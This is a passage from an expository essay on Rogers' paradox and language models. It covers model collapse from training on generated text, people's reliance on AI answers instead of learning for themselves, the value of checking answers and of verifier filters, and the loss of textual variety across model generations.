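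Rogers argued that if culture benefits us, it must have some feature that his model leaves out. One such feature is the ratchet. According to *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009), Boyd and Richerson showed that average payoffs rise if copiers can improve what they copy.

### When people can ask a model

Language models can also repeat things that are no longer true. Le tested this with invented facts about 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. Some of the people moved between generations of models. In one set of tests, 40 per cent moved each time, and each model's training text was 30 per cent up-to-date text and 70 per cent text from the previous model.

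Models that started from the original weights in each generation gave the right city for 12 per cent of people and an outdated one for 8 per cent. Models that continued from their predecessor's weights gave the right city for 28 per cent and an outdated one for 21 per cent. With only current text, 53 per cent of answers were right and at most 3 per cent were outdated. Keeping old text protects rare words, but old text doesn't show who has since moved.

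Someone has to write the current text, but people may stop finding things out if they can ask a model instead. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added to Rogers' population an AI system that learns from everyone at once and that people could consult without penalty. In the long run, the population knew no more about the world than it had without the system. The result was the same when the system was unavailable whenever people would have done better to learn for themselves.

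Le worked out what happens when people's writing also trains the next model. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it out for oneself takes away 0.3, people switch to asking the model until it is right only 70 per cent of the time, when asking is no better than finding out. A more accurate model would attract more users, so fewer people would supply fresh knowledge and its accuracy would fall again. If models also wrote half of the training text directly, about 25 per cent of people would have to keep finding things out for themselves, instead of 12 per cent.

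This result is weaker when people's learning costs differ. Le tried costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, keeping the average at 0.3, with models writing 30 per cent of the text. The average payoff was then 0.84 with a model and 0.70 without one. People with low costs kept learning for themselves, and those with high costs benefited from asking the model. Varied costs are closer to real life, since a pharmacist can check a dose far more easily than a patient can. Neither Le nor Collins and colleagues tested these predictions on real users.

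Asking an AI system could also make people worse at learning. Collins and colleagues simulated this by cutting a person's chance of learning successfully by a tenth each time they used the system. Even when people checked its answers, the population ended up knowing less than without this effect. When people could also learn from one another, though this took more effort, they gradually stopped using the system and recovered.

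### Checking before copying

The usual solution to Rogers' paradox is to copy first and learn for oneself only if the copy proves wrong. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, found that this strategy always beats copying alone and usually beats learning alone. It can fail if copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes a lot, or copying takes much more effort than learning.

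In Le's example, suppose checking a model's answer lowers a person's payoff by 0.05. If the model is right with probability *a*, someone who checks gets 1 − 0.05 − 0.3(1 − *a*) on average, since she loses another 0.3 only when the model is wrong. Someone who trusts the model without checking gets *a*. The two do equally well when *a* is about 0.93, so the population settles there, well above 0.7. Some people still don't check, but they benefit from the corrections that others write down.

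This works only if checking takes little effort. When the model is right 70 per cent of the time, a checker gets 0.91 minus the effort of checking, so checking is worthwhile only if that effort is below 0.21. A reader can confirm a quotation in seconds if the model cites the page, but nobody can check a manioc recipe that way.

Another way to resolve the paradox is to choose whom to copy. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) reports that directing each learner to a suitable source resolved it in simulation. Whoever directs the learners must then know which sources are good, so they take on some of the checking. Rendell and colleagues also tried having learners copy only if learning on their own failed. This could also resolve the paradox, but under some conditions random copying still won, so a strategy that is better for the group won't necessarily spread.

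Developers can filter generated text before they train on it, but a filter helps only if it brings in information from outside. Le kept the half of OPT-125m's output to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, 5 per cent of the rare words were left, compared with 57 per cent when Le kept a random half. Favouring likely text is like copying whatever is most common. A filter that favoured rare words raised the share of them that the Darwin trigram models kept from 20 to 56 per cent, but the models' perplexity grew 12.3 times instead of 7.7 times, because many rare sequences are mistakes.

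Program tests and proof checkers are much better filters because their results don't depend on how familiar the text looks. A false proof can't pass from model to model if Lean rejects it at every step. Le did not test such filters, but cites work in which verification prevented collapse, and other work in which a verifier could improve a model only to the verifier's own level. A set of tests misses any fault that its author didn't think of. Tests also do little to preserve variety. A filter that accepts every correct proof would accept a thousand versions of the same argument, and wouldn't detect the loss of an unusual method. Most writing can't be checked this way, because a program can't establish that a history of Tasmania is fair or that a metaphor is worth keeping.

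### Uniform text

Text can lose variety without becoming less accurate. Le counted the different three-word sequences in every 1,000 words that OPT-125m wrote. After ten generations, there were 940 when a random half of the model's output was kept, and 267 when the most likely half was kept. A developer who wants clean, typical prose could accidentally cause some of this loss, since fluent text tends to be likely text.

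Uniformity matters even if each piece of writing is good. If 100 people guess the weight of an ox and each is typically wrong by 10 kilograms, their average guess is typically wrong by 1 kilogram when their errors are independent. If relying on a shared source gives any two people's errors a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 7 kilograms. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* describes how people who form opinions from other people's views make a human group's combined judgement less useful. It suggests that people can benefit from seeking out original opinions.

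Machines can add variety as well as remove it. Professional Go players, for example, began to try more new moves after strong Go programs appeared. Le credits *Machine culture*, a 2023 review by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, with setting out a programme for studying machines as participants in cultural evolution. Experiments that train models only on their own output are incomplete by that standard, because they leave out the people who choose what to ask, rewrite the answers and decide what to publish. To measure how models affect human writing, researchers would need to follow the same kinds of writers before and after they began to use models. Otherwise, a change in who publishes could look like a change in how people write.
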